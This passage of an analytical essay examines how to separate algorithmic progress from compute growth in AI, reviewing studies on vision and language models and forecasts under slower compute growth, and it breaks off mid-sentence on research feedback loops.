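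Better use of hardware would have the same effect. Hardware-based compute estimates usually assume that processors reach 30% of their peak speed, so if true utilisation rose, the estimates would miss some of the growth in compute. To produce the whole pooled trend, utilisation would have to rise from about 12% to 62%, which is hard to believe. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% for most training on recent hardware, and a rise across that entire range in nine years would give a trend of 0.017, about half the pooled one.

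The real effect should be smaller, because Besiroglu and colleagues average these estimates with operation counts where they can. It could even be negative if peak speeds rose faster than software could exploit them. Using only models with operation counts would remove the problem.

### Selective reporting and noisy compute estimates

Besiroglu and colleagues discuss selection and measurement error at some length, but only as possible sources of bias in their estimates of the elasticities and the capital share. They suspect that relying on papers that report compute makes compute look too productive. But they add that the expertise behind such projects probably raises the human capital estimates too, so the capital share may not be too high. They also left out models whose training or test settings they could not find.

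Including only papers that report compute affects the trend only if reporting habits changed over time. If only the strongest papers reported compute in 2013 but ordinary ones did so by 2020, the average quality of the sample would fall and push the trend down. If weaker papers became less likely to report it, the trend would go up. Papers that don't report compute still report accuracy, so one could compare their gains with those in the sample, year by year.

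Besiroglu and colleagues point out that noise in the compute estimates would make their results understate the importance of compute. This bias makes their main conclusion conservative, but not their estimate of the trend. If typical compute had grown as fast as compute in the most demanding models, underestimating the compute elasticity by only 0.034 would create the entire pooled trend.

However, it is unclear which way measurement error biases the time trend. The pooled estimates suggest that later papers used less compute than otherwise similar earlier ones, and if so, the error would push the trend down. Average compute by year would settle the direction. The paper's account of measurement error is sensible for the capital share but leaves the trend mostly unexamined.

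### Older baselines and the log-odds scale

Measured gains grow with the age of the baseline, so if the age of baselines rose from 12 to 16 months, that would produce the whole pooled trend without any change in research. This could easily happen, since researchers like to keep famous old models in their comparison tables. But faster publication through preprints would make baselines younger and push the trend down.

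Other researchers could check this by dating every baseline, or by measuring each gain against the best accuracy published exactly a year earlier. Besiroglu and colleagues link to their baseline data.

The log-odds scale could also account for the whole trend. A small gain in accuracy, P, raises the log-odds by roughly the gain divided by P(1 − P), and this denominator shrinks as accuracy rises above 50%. An increase in accuracy from 75% to 83% shrinks it by a quarter, which over nine years gives a trend of 0.032.

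The effect reverses for scores below 50%. Object detection is usually scored by average precision, and most models of the time scored below 50% or not far above it on MS COCO. If Besiroglu and colleagues used this score and baselines rose from 30% to 50%, equal improvements in percentage points would give a trend of about −0.02. The scale alone could then explain why image classification has a larger trend than object detection, though the difference could also be chance.

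The logistic curve also assumes that a model can reach 100% accuracy, but some test images have wrong or ambiguous labels. If the true limit were 95%, the step from 86% to 90% would be a gain of 0.633 instead of 0.382. Assuming a limit of 100% would then understate late gains and lower the estimated trend.

One could test for these effects by fitting the equation to both of ImageNet's standard scores. Top-1 accuracy requires the model's first guess to be right, and top-5 accuracy requires the right answer to be among its five best guesses, so top-5 scores are closer to the ceiling. If the trend were strong with one score and absent with the other, it would be hard to attribute the trend to more productive research.

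### The publication date in the human capital measure

The neural network that estimates human capital receives each paper's publication date so that it can correct for growth in citations. Citations became more plentiful as machine learning grew, so an h-index of 20 meant less in 2021 than in 2012.

But the date could also distort the human capital scores. If citations per paper rose quickly and then levelled off, the linear last step of each prediction might not fit that pattern well, and the network could predict better by including part of that pattern in the human capital scores. Two equally skilled teams from different years would then get different scores.

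If scores drifted up by 5% a year for this reason, the estimated trend would be too low by about 0.015 a year, because the human capital term would absorb that amount. A downward drift would make the estimated trend too high. The measure also omits working time, so the estimated trend would be too high if projects got longer or if people not listed as authors helped more.

One could check the effect of the date by ranking each author's record against others from the same year, retraining the network without the date, and fitting the equation again. This would also remove any real change in average skill, so the new trend might not be better than the original. A large difference between the two trends would still show that the trend depends on how the network handles dates.

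### How much better measurement can explain

Economists had a similar argument in the 1960s about the American economy. Jorgenson and Griliches (1967) proposed in *The Explanation of Productivity Change* that almost no productivity growth would remain if statisticians measured output and inputs accurately. They started from conventional figures for 1945 to 1965, in which output grew by 3.49% a year and inputs by 1.83%, and then corrected one kind of error at a time.

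| Correction, added to those above it | Share of output growth that inputs explain |
|---|---|
| None | 52.4% |
| Better weights for combining goods and inputs | 54.3% |
| Prices of buildings, equipment and inventories | 61.0% |
| Hours worked and use of machines | 71.6% |
| Different kinds of capital | 82.7% |
| Workers' education | 96.7% |

Estimated productivity growth fell from 1.60% a year to 0.10%. Jorgenson and Griliches thought that people accumulate knowledge as they do other capital: "Costs must be incurred if benefits are to be achieved." They did not conclude from the lower estimate that knowledge was unimportant.

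Denison, in *Some Major Issues in Productivity Analysis* (1969), disagreed. He estimated productivity's contribution at 1.37 percentage points a year for 1950 to 1962. He also showed that their result depended on the starting year. Their series gives 0.74% if it starts in 1948, after the worst distortions of wartime price controls and reconversion had passed. It gives 0.01% between 1950 and 1961, and 2.01% from 1961 to 1965. A time trend fitted to these data would give little information about any particular decade.

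Denison accepted that the official price index for buildings was probably biased, but he rejected Jorgenson and Griliches's correction for equipment. They had replaced the price index for business equipment with one for consumer durables, which raised the estimated growth of the equipment stock from 4.1% to 5.6% a year for 1950 to 1962. Denison objected that cars were the only important product the two indexes had in common.

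The largest source of disagreement was the adjustment for how intensively firms used their capital. Jorgenson and Griliches inferred the adjustment from the use of electric motors in manufacturing and applied it to the whole private economy. They considered the utilisation data the most serious weakness of their study. Later research mostly found that measurement error explains a significant part, but not all, of the residual.

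I think the most useful lesson for deep learning is Jorgenson and Griliches's rule that each correction needs its own data. An analyst who instead infers an input's quality from the unexplained growth removes the residual by definition. A 5.1-fold rise in hidden compute would explain the pooled trend, but only records of that compute could show that the rise happened.

### Knowledge that others paid for

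A model could still show a time trend even with a complete record of each team's inputs, because teams also use knowledge produced by the rest of the field. They can use a new network design or programming library for free, although other people used labour and compute to develop it. Economists call such benefits spillovers. Jorgenson and Griliches measured inputs through market transactions, so a benefit that a firm receives for free would count as productivity in their accounts.

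To an individual team, a spillover looks like autonomous progress. Suppose shared tools affect every team's gain with an elasticity of 0.30, and their quality is proportional to the number of people building them. If that number grows by 11% a year, every team sees a trend of about 0.03 without increasing its own inputs. If the number stops growing, the trend disappears, though technology still improves. A laboratory with a fixed budget can therefore benefit from this trend while the field around it grows, but the trend would end if the whole field held its inputs constant.

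One group trains a backbone, and hundreds of others then download it. Counting the backbone's compute for every team that uses it would be right for measuring what went into each model, but it would count the same compute hundreds of times in a total of what the whole field used.

Spillovers also matter for today's companies. Denain and Wu suggest that companies behind the frontier can learn from the leaders' publications, rumours or data generated by the leaders' models. These companies should therefore need fewer experiments and spend a larger share of their R&D compute on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai does not, so the evidence is weak. But Anthropic has said that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models. A regression on MiniMax's own inputs would leave out the labour and compute used to build Claude.

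One way to test for spillovers is to replace the date in the model with the whole field's research effort and compute in earlier years. This would hardly work with computer vision alone, because both rose along with the date. The test would need data from several fields that grew at different speeds. Another option is to compare teams that published at the same time but differed in whether they could use a newly released library or backbone. If the teams with access gained more from the same measured inputs, at least part of the trend probably came from work done outside those teams.

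## Separating time from compute in language models

A time term can only be told apart from an input if the two move differently, and in language modelling they mostly have not. The compute used to train notable AI models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. Suppose it had grown at exactly that rate, g, while performance depended on compute with elasticity β and drifted upwards at rate λ:

$$\log Y = \beta\log C + \lambda t, \qquad \log C = \log C_0 + gt$$

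Substituting the second equation into the first gives

$$\log Y = \text{constant} + (\beta g + \lambda)\,t$$

The data determine only the sum βg + λ. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, g is 1.41 in natural logs. If log performance rises by 0.30 a year, an elasticity (β) of 0.10 with a time trend (λ) of 0.16 fits as well as an elasticity of 0.21 with no trend. Another decade of the same growth would not help to choose between them.

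Real growth in compute is less regular, so a regression can estimate the effects of time and compute separately, but imprecisely. If r is the correlation between log compute and the date, the standard errors of both coefficients grow by a factor of 1/√(1 − r²). This factor is 3.2 at a correlation of 0.95 and 7.1 at 0.99. At 0.99, the analyst needs about 50 times as many observations to reach the precision that uncorrelated inputs would give.

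### The same problem in learning curves

Researchers who study manufacturing have argued about this for decades. Under Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aeroplanes in 1936, the cost of a product falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative production. Under the general form of Moore's law, it falls by a fixed percentage each year. If production grows by 20% a year, cumulative production eventually grows at the same rate and doubles every 3.8 years. A cost that falls by 7% a year then also falls by 24% per doubling, so both laws describe it equally well.

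In 2013, Nagy and colleagues tested such laws on 62 technologies. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law was nearly as accurate because production tended to grow exponentially. William Nordhaus warned that learning rates estimated from this kind of data are generally too high. Without a time term, the estimated effect of experience includes cost reductions that would have happened anyway. Lower costs also increase sales, so some of the experience results from falling costs rather than causing them.

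Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer separated the effects of experience and time by studying American production during the Second World War. Military needs largely determined demand, and output was much less closely tied to the date than usual. They attributed the fall in costs about equally to experience and to an exogenous time trend.

Language modelling has had no such shock, but it has two other kinds of variation: models published at the same time differ enormously in compute, and researchers can train old designs today.

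### A year term in a scaling law

A scaling law gives a model's error as a function of its size and training data. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, took a well-known law from 2022, called Chinchilla after one of the models behind it, and let both inputs become more effective over time:

$$L = E + A\,N^{-\alpha}\,e^{-\alpha_{\text{year}}t} + B\,D^{-\beta}\,e^{-\beta_{\text{year}}t}$$

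L is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). N is the number of parameters, the weights that training adjusts, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is a loss that no model can get below, and t is the publication date, in years from a fixed starting point.

Dividing a year coefficient by its exponent gives the rate at which that input becomes more effective. Training compute is roughly 6ND, so the two rates add up, and the compute needed for a given loss halves every

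$$T = \frac{\ln 2}{\alpha_{\text{year}}/\alpha + \beta_{\text{year}}/\beta}$$

years. Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to about 231 models from 2012 to 2023, using their scores on three standard collections of text. The halving time was 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

Neither year coefficient is individually significant. The year coefficient for parameters is 0.004, with an interval from −0.058 to 0.032, and the one for data is 0.036, with an interval from −0.002 to 0.080. When random resampling of the models raises one, it tends to lower the other, so their combined effect is much better determined than either alone. With exponents of 0.068 for parameters and 0.040 for data, the published coefficients give a halving time of 8.7 months, with 94% of the progress coming through the data term. That percentage means little, because better use of data and better use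 of parameters are barely distinguishable in the fit.

Ho and colleagues chose this version from about 90 by leave-one-out cross-validation. They fitted the equation to all the models but one, predicted the loss of the one left out, and repeated this for every model. The chosen version had a mean squared error of 0.0486. The lowest error was 0.0485, but that version used two more parameters and gave each text collection its own rate of progress. Across the ten best versions, the median halving time was 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

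Cross-validation can do little to separate time from compute, though it is a sensible way to choose an equation for prediction. When time and compute rise together, an equation that overstates the effect of one can predict a held-out model's performance almost as well as the correct equation. In addition, all 15 basic structures that Ho and colleagues list allow the use of parameters, data or both to improve over time, so the list has no version without time for comparison.

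The uncertainty grows quickly over long periods. Over nine years, the ends of the 8.4-month estimate's interval imply gains of about 190-fold and 17 million-fold. Ho and colleagues' main estimate is that better methods between 2014 and 2023 were equivalent to about 22,000 times more compute, while actual compute grew about a million-fold. They found no pair of models in their data with a gain as large as 22,000-fold, and they warn that new methods and larger scale arrived together, so their contributions are hard to separate.

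The year terms also reflect changes other than better algorithms. Better training text has the same effect in this equation as better use of the same text. Later models also often process longer passages at once, which makes the next token easier to predict. A rough calculation by Ho and colleagues puts the yearly benefit of this at 10 to 60% of that from algorithmic progress. The estimated halving time also depends on how data is defined. Counting every training token, including repeats, and dropping models for which this count is unknown shortens it to 3.5 months, with an interval of 1.4 to 20.9 months.

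### When laboratories choose their own inputs

The equation assumes that everyone has equally good methods on a given date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, examined what happens if they do not. He kept only the data term and took logs:

$$\ln L = \ln B - \beta\ln D - \beta_{\text{year}}t - \beta\varepsilon$$

Here ε is how far a laboratory's methods are ahead of the average for that date. Laboratories probably choose how much data and compute to use based on how well their methods work, which would make ε and D correlated and bias the estimate of β.

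The direction of the bias is unclear. Laboratories with the largest datasets may also have the best engineers, in which case too much progress is attributed to data and the estimated rate of progress is too low. But a laboratory with better methods may need less data to release the leading model, which would make the estimate too high. Whitfill simulated both cases using the real dates and dataset sizes and a true rate of progress of 45% a year. A correlation of 0.5 between data and quality gave an estimate of 16.5%, and a correlation of −0.5 gave 93%. The size of the bias depends on how much variation in quality he assumed.

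He also noticed that Ho and colleagues' exponent for data is 0.04, while experiments that hold methods fixed give about 0.37. Since the rate of progress is β_year/β, he suggested as a first pass that their estimate of that rate may be about nine times too high.

That correction is too large by his own equations. They imply that selection leaves the sum βg + β_year unchanged, where g is now the growth rate of datasets, so raising β by 0.33 must lower β_year by 0.33g. The estimate of β_year is only 0.036, so it would become negative if datasets grew by more than about 12% a year. They grew far faster than that, so the correction would mean that language modelling methods had been getting worse for a decade.

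Much of the gap between the exponents probably comes from the floor E. In the experiments, the exponent applies only to the loss above the floor. Ho and colleagues' preferred equation sets the floor to zero, so their exponent applies to the whole loss. The original Chinchilla constants include a floor of 1.69 and a data exponent of 0.28. With these constants and unlimited parameters, a 1% increase in data lowers the whole loss by about 0.12% at a billion tokens and 0.05% at 100 billion, which is close to Ho and colleagues' exponent of 0.04. They also tried an equation with a floor and found similar exponents, but the estimated floor was about zero, and they acknowledge that their data determine it poorly.

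Whitfill's general objection still holds, because nobody knows how laboratories' choices have biased the year terms. He recommends using either experiments or an outside event that changes compute without changing the quality of methods.

### Release dates and developers in 809 models

Differences between laboratories become less of a problem if each gets its own intercept. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, did this for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025:

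$$\ln\frac{y_i}{1-y_i} = \beta_0 + \beta_c\log_{10}c_i + \delta_t + \nu_j + \varepsilon_i$$

The left side is the log-odds of model i's guessing-corrected score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. On the right, c is training compute, δ is a period effect for one of three release windows, ν is a developer effect, and ε is the remainder specific to the model.

This resembles the equation for vision models, but the left side is the level of performance instead of a gain over a baseline. A rising period effect therefore means better performance at given compute, where the vision trend meant faster improvement. Mertens and colleagues convert a period effect into a compute multiplier:

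$$M = 10^{\delta/\beta_c}$$

Across all 809 models, a tenfold increase in compute adds 0.789 to the log-odds, and being in the last period rather than the first adds 0.692, so M is 7.5. The midpoints of these periods are about 1.6 years apart, so the gain is roughly 3.5-fold a year. If the errors in the two coefficients are independent, the 95% interval for M is about 2 to 25.

The middle period, from late 2023 to mid-2024, has an effect of 0.702, slightly more than the last period's. On these estimates, all the shared progress came between the first and middle periods, so a straight line through the three periods would wrongly suggest steady progress. Mertens and colleagues also tried quarterly effects and a curved monthly trend, and the developers' advantages hardly changed.

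The multiplier also varies widely between groups of models. The table lists the published coefficients, with standard errors in brackets, and the multiplier each pair implies.

| Models | Number | Effect of tenfold compute | Last period against first | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 809 | 0.789 (0.192) | 0.692 (0.128) | 7.5 |
| Major developers | 122 | 0.885 (0.142) | 0.307 (0.230) | 2.2 |
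| Major developers, smaller half | 61 | 1.096 (0.240) | 0.257 (0.468) | 1.7 |
| Major developers, larger half | 61 | 0.467 (0.116) | 0.799 (0.271) | 51 |

Across all major developers, shared progress is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the larger half it is significant and very large, partly because the estimated effect of compute is low there. The headline figure of 7.5 comes mostly from small developers' models, many of which are modified copies. The data contain 770 models derived from only 211 base models, and each copy has its own upload date but its base model's training data. Fine-tuning a 2023 model in 2025 therefore adds a 2025 observation with 2023 technology, which lowers the later period effects.

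Compute efficiency varies more between developers than between periods. Microsoft's models use compute about 60 times as efficiently as those of small developers, and DeepSeek's use it 2.3 times as efficiently. Even among models from the same company and period, one at the 90th percentile of efficiency is 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th.

To see what drove progress, Mertens and colleagues compared two pairs of models, each with an early and a late model. The frontier pair was Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, the best-scoring models of the first and last periods. For the other pair, they looked for the smallest models from major developers that scored at least 15%. The table shows how much each part of the equation contributed to the change in log-odds.

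| Contribution | Frontier: from 30.2% to 84.6% | Small models: from 16.6% to 18.0% |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Specific to the model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total, with rounding | +2.5 | +0.1 |

Compute grew about 5,000-fold at the frontier, which more than accounts for the improvement there. In the small models, compute fell 50-fold, and shared progress and the developer's own methods compensated for the drop in about equal parts.

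The frontier result depends on applying the average effect of compute to the largest models. If the coefficient for the larger half of major developers' models (0.467) is used instead, the same growth in compute contributes only 1.7 and the period effect contributes 0.8. Compute still contributes most, but its contribution is about twice that of time rather than four times. The result also relies on an outside estimate of GPT-4.5's compute. If models with such estimates are excluded, the best late model is DeepSeek V3, and compute contributes 1.5 and shared progress 0.7.

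Nvidia made Minitron 4B, the later model in the small-model comparison, by cutting down a larger model and retraining what was left. A compute estimate based on Minitron's own parameters and tokens leaves out the larger model's training, so some of the apparent efficiency comes from compute that Nvidia used earlier.

### Training old designs again

An experiment can compare model designs without using their dates. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained old and new designs on the same data and compared the compute each needed to reach the same loss. The ratio of these amounts of compute is the compute-equivalent gain.

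They began with a Transformer of 3.6 million parameters. The Transformer is the design that has dominated language modelling since its introduction in 2017. They replaced one modern component at a time with an older one:

| Component | Older version | Gain from the modern version |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation, which keeps signals inside the network in a stable range | after each layer instead of before | 1.87 |
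| Optimiser, which adjusts the weights | SGD instead of AdamW | 1.67 |
| Position encoding, which marks the order of words | sinusoidal instead of rotary | 1.44 |
| Activation function | GeLU instead of SwiGLU | 1.17 |
| Learning-rate schedule | several | under 1.05 |

These gains overlap. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from adopting the Transformer, predicts that the modern model is 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the main earlier design. When Gundlach and colleagues trained both, it was 7.9 times as efficient. Even with generous estimates from other studies for better data, better tokenisers and mixture-of-experts designs (which use only part of the network for each token), the total at this scale is about 76, far below 22,000.

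They then trained each design at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for Transformers and 20.5 million for LSTMs, and fitted a power law to the loss above an assumed floor of 1.9. The exponent was 0.067 for LSTMs, 0.089 for an early Transformer and 0.093 for a modern one. The modern components hardly change the exponent, but the switch from LSTM to Transformer does, and so its value increases with scale. For the early Transformer the gain is proportional to

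$$C^{\,0.089/0.067-1} = C^{\,0.33}$$

where C is the compute used to train the Transformer. Each tenfold increase in compute roughly doubles the gain. The published fits give these values:

| Operations used by the Transformer | Compute an LSTM needs for the same loss |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 14 times as much |
| 10¹⁸ | 62 times |
| 10²⁰ | 280 times |
| 10²² | 1,300 times |

A single invention can therefore look like continuous progress. Suppose everyone adopts the Transformer in 2017 and nobody invents anything afterwards. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the Transformer's advantage over LSTMs grows by about 60% a year. An equation with one fixed exponent and a year term would attribute at least part of that growth to time, even though the growth would stop if compute stopped growing.

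The choice of reference architecture affects the measured growth rate just as much. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers. Their efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but does not grow relative to ordinary Transformers, because they are about twice as efficient as those throughout the series.

For the compute levels of 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² operations, Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct a total gain of 3,360 since 2012, or 2.1-fold a year:

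- 352-fold from replacing LSTMs with Transformers
- 3.7-fold from a better balance between model size and data
- 2.6-fold from everything else they counted

Advice on balancing model size and data changed after 2020, when an influential study recommended spending most extra compute on larger models. The Chinchilla study later showed that data should grow just as fast as model size. The benefit of following the newer advice also increases with scale, though Gundlach and colleagues calculated it from published formulas and do not know how many developers had followed the earlier advice. On a log scale, the two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total. The reconstructed total is about 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' figure of 22,000.

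### How far the experiments reach

The experiments establish that the Transformer's advantage grew with compute, but they covered only a small range. At 40 tokens per parameter and six operations per parameter per token, the largest runs used around 10¹⁷ operations. The power laws use only results from 10¹⁶ operations upwards, so they are fitted to about one order of magnitude of compute and extrapolated across five more.

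The estimated total gain is sensitive to the fitted exponents. Their confidence intervals are at most ±0.001, but these don't account for the possibility that one design was better tuned than the other. Gundlach and colleagues therefore raised and lowered the difference between the exponents by 25%. The total gain then ranges from 485 to 35,860 if the curve must pass through the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations, and from 17 to 2.16 million if it need not. Scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain on a logarithmic scale in every case, so their large share is better supported than the total.

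Tuning is a concern because researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and almost no time learning how to scale LSTMs. With the right settings, LSTMs might scale better than they did in these experiments. But the experiments used passages of only 128 tokens, and Transformers tend to have a larger advantage on long passages. Gundlach and colleagues also ran no experiments on data quality and left out later training stages, such as reinforcement learning.

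The studies that rely on published models neither confirm nor refute the scale dependence. Ho and colleagues found that equations whose exponents change over time predicted nearly as well as the one they chose. Mertens and colleagues let the effect of compute differ between periods. The estimated effect rose 25%, from 0.642 to 0.802 per tenfold increase in compute, but the standard error of the change was 0.193, larger than the change itself. They report no significant shift, but the estimates were too imprecise to detect one of that size. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places models on a common scale of capability, has too few starting models across different levels of compute to test for scale dependence. Its direct estimates of progress at a given amount of compute range from 0.1 to 1.6 points a year on that scale.

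*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* accepts the experiments as conclusive evidence against the usual model, in which capability is the product of algorithm quality A and training compute T. Its appendix considers an extreme alternative:

$$\text{capability} = \min(A,\,T)\times T$$

Better algorithms raise capability only while A is below T. Once A reaches T, capability stays at T² until someone adds compute. If A has always been below T, both models predict the same history, so no regression on past data could distinguish them.

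In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an informal essay for Epoch AI, Ho is more sceptical. He finds scale dependence plausible, but is reluctant to rely so heavily on one study that extrapolates across five orders of magnitude. The essay discusses an earlier version of the experiments, in which the total gain exceeded 20,000 at 10²³ operations. Ho's other explanation is better training data, including text generated by stronger models. Gains from better data would also appear in a year term, and they need not depend on scale.

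### Estimates for recent models

Newer estimates of algorithmic progress are mostly higher, but they measure different things.

| Source | What it measures | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Loss on standard texts, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold (1.8 to 6.3) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Methods of 2023 against LSTMs, at the compute levels of 2023 | 2.1-fold |
| Mertens and colleagues | Progress shared by all developers, 2022–2025 | about 3.5-fold |
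| Epoch AI | Best guess for all training, including later stages | 10-fold (2 to 50) |
| MIRI | Most compute-efficient model at each capability level, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold |

The highest figures are from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each capability level, the paper fits a line over time to the training compute of models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. The median slope is a 16-fold fall in compute per year, and an average with subjective weights gives about 60-fold. The author forecast a 20-fold fall for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

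Such a line follows record-setting models, so it includes every developer's private methods and the luckiest individual models, while a period effect measures the average. The two can differ greatly in the same data. Mertens and colleagues found a 7.5-fold gain from shared progress, but the compute needed to score 15% on their test fell 50-fold among major developers and about 8,000-fold among all developers. These falls took at most 2.2 years, so the annual rates were at least 6-fold and 59-fold.

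The slope also depends on the level of capability. In image classification, Erdil and Besiroglu found that the compute needed for 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 88% halved every 0.67 months. Taken literally, a halving time of 0.67 months means a fall of more than 200,000-fold a year. Few models reach a high threshold, so a single efficient model can determine the slope. The discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* includes slopes for three intermediate capability levels, which correspond to falls of 16- to 26-fold a year. Developers may also have tuned recent models to the tests, and reasoning models use extra compute when they answer, which isn't counted as training compute.

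Apparent agreement between estimates can also mislead. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates that imply halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months. The first is Ho and colleagues' result, the second is a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the third comes from the prices of running open models, adjusted for cheaper hardware. Prices and training loss can fall at similar rates for unrelated reasons, so these figures do not corroborate each other the way repeated measurements of one quantity would.

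Epoch AI reports that in the year before its essay, capabilities kept improving although training compute grew little. A long enough pause of this kind would help separate time from compute, because time would pass with little growth in compute. Wartime production played a similar role for learning curves. The comparison would have to include the compute that companies use for later training stages, experiments and generating data.

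## Using a time term in a forecast

While compute grows steadily, a forecaster can extrapolate a fitted trend without knowing what causes it. The cause matters when compute growth changes, and one reason to expect a slowdown is that larger investments have longer lead times. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates these delays. Renting processors for less than $30 million involves almost no delay, but a $3 billion data centre takes one to two years, and a new cutting-edge chip factory, at about $300 billion, takes four to five.

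### If compute growth halves

If human capital stays flat, the pooled vision estimates of Besiroglu and colleagues imply that growth in compute of 0.95 log units a year, the pace of the most compute-intensive image classification models, adds about 0.168 a year to the log of the gain over baseline. The time trend adds another 0.032, for a total of about 0.200 a year.

If compute growth halves, its contribution falls to 0.084. If the trend is autonomous, it still adds 0.032, and the total is 0.116, 42% lower than before. If the trend came from compute, for instance from trial runs not counted in the compute figures, it halves too, and the total is 0.100, 50% lower than before.

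The 42% would also hold if the trend came from shared software, as long as the number of people building that software kept growing. For this forecast, it is enough to know whether the cause of the trend will slow along with compute.

The two answers are close because the trend accounts for only 16% of the total. The fall in the autonomous case is 36% with the estimates from six-month windows and 44% with those from 18-month windows. Uncertainty about past compute growth has a larger effect. If compute doubled only every 34.3 months, the slow end of the confidence interval, the fall is 29%.

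These percentages apply at the start of the slowdown. Later, the trend coefficient should change as the drag from the stock of knowledge changes. In the earlier example with θ at 1/2, the productivity constant B drifts up by 0.132 a year. If that drift continued, knowledge would eventually grow at 0.60 a year with the old compute growth, or 0.43 if compute growth halved. A forecaster who carries 0.032 forward unchanged would miss this 28% fall in the long-run growth rate.

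The choice matters more for language models, where algorithms account for a much larger share of estimated progress. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) combines better hardware, more investment and more efficient algorithms into growth in effective compute of about 10-fold a year. Compute for the largest training runs has grown about 4-fold a year, which leaves 2.5-fold for algorithms. If compute growth slows to 2-fold and algorithms keep improving at the same rate, effective compute grows 5-fold a year, or about 3,100-fold in five years. If algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute growth, effective compute grows 3.2-fold a year, or about 320-fold in five years.

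### A forecast with no independent clock

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) built a model in which algorithmic progress depends entirely on compute, and used it to forecast the time horizon of AI systems. The time horizon, a measure from the AI evaluation organisation METR, is the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI system completes with a given reliability, usually 50%. It doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

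In the notation used so far, the model has two equations:

$$Y = F(AC), \qquad \dot A \propto A^{\theta}E^{\eta}$$

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency, which multiplies training compute. E is experimental compute, the compute companies use for research rather than final training runs, and η is its elasticity. The date does not appear in either equation. If experimental compute grows at a steady rate and θ is below 1, algorithmic efficiency eventually grows at r times that rate, where r = η/(1 − θ).

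Whitfill and colleagues also assume that training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, g. The growth rate of the time horizon is then

$$g_Y = \varepsilon\,(1+r)\,g$$

where ε is the elasticity of the time horizon with respect to training compute. If ε and r are constant, halving compute growth halves the growth of the time horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues leave researchers out of the model to keep it simple, and they think it plausible that compute is the main bottleneck. Leaving out researchers also rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own software at an accelerating pace without more hardware. They say the model stops being accurate if one begins. They ignore the transition to a new growth rate, which they expect to take months while compute grows quickly.

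Past data cannot confirm the main assumption because compute rose steadily over time. Whitfill and colleagues estimate algorithmic progress at about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval of 1.9 to 37. If this progress did not depend on compute, and training compute grew 4.1-fold a year, halving compute growth would lower the time horizon's growth rate by only 26%. The horizon's doubling time would lengthen from seven months to nine and a half, compared with fourteen in their model.

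They tested whether ε is constant using two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Training methods are nearly the same within each family, while compute varies by about four orders of magnitude across the two. A single elasticity explained 91% of the variation within the groups they compared, and 95% after they adjusted for how well each model's size and data were balanced. They estimated many of the time horizons from other benchmarks, and the horizons levelled off somewhat among the largest models. More importantly, a comparison that holds methods fixed cannot show what produces new methods.

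The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its compute spending to 2030, as reported by the news site The Information. Compute grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and then slows. After 2030, the forecast assumes that growth continues at the 2029–2030 rate. Under these assumptions, an AI system that completes one-month tasks half the time arrives in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continues. At 80% reliability, the same milestone comes seven years later than the old trend suggests. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period.

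The delays also depend on ε staying constant beyond the range of the data. Whitfill and colleagues get a slightly better fit to the two model families when they let ε decline as compute grows. With that change, the delay for one-week tasks at 50% reliability rises from two years to seven.

A variant of the model adds researchers by treating research input as a Cobb-Douglas combination of labour and experimental compute, with a weight of 0.67 on labour and OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year. If compute growth halves and hiring continues at that rate, the growth of the time horizon falls by about 45% instead of 50%. Staff growth therefore provides about a tenth of the total growth, and it acts like a time term in this forecast because it continues regardless of compute. If hiring slows as much as compute, which Whitfill and colleagues find plausible because the same investment pays for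 both, the growth of the time horizon falls by the full 50%.

The 45% figure is sensitive to the assumed rate of staff growth. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, cites estimates of 2- to 3-fold annual staff growth at leading AI companies. With those rates, the same calculation gives a fall of between 40% and 43%.

### When AI systems do more of the research

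A constant trend can also be too pessimistic. If better AI systems make research more productive, algorithmic progress speeds up even when the number of researchers and computers grows no faster than before. A trend estimated before this feedback became important would leave out most of its effect.

Cunningham and colleagues follow the effect of a better algorithm around the loop. It makes AI systems more capable, more capable systems add to research effort, and the extra effort produces more algorithmic progress. Progress accelerates by itself if

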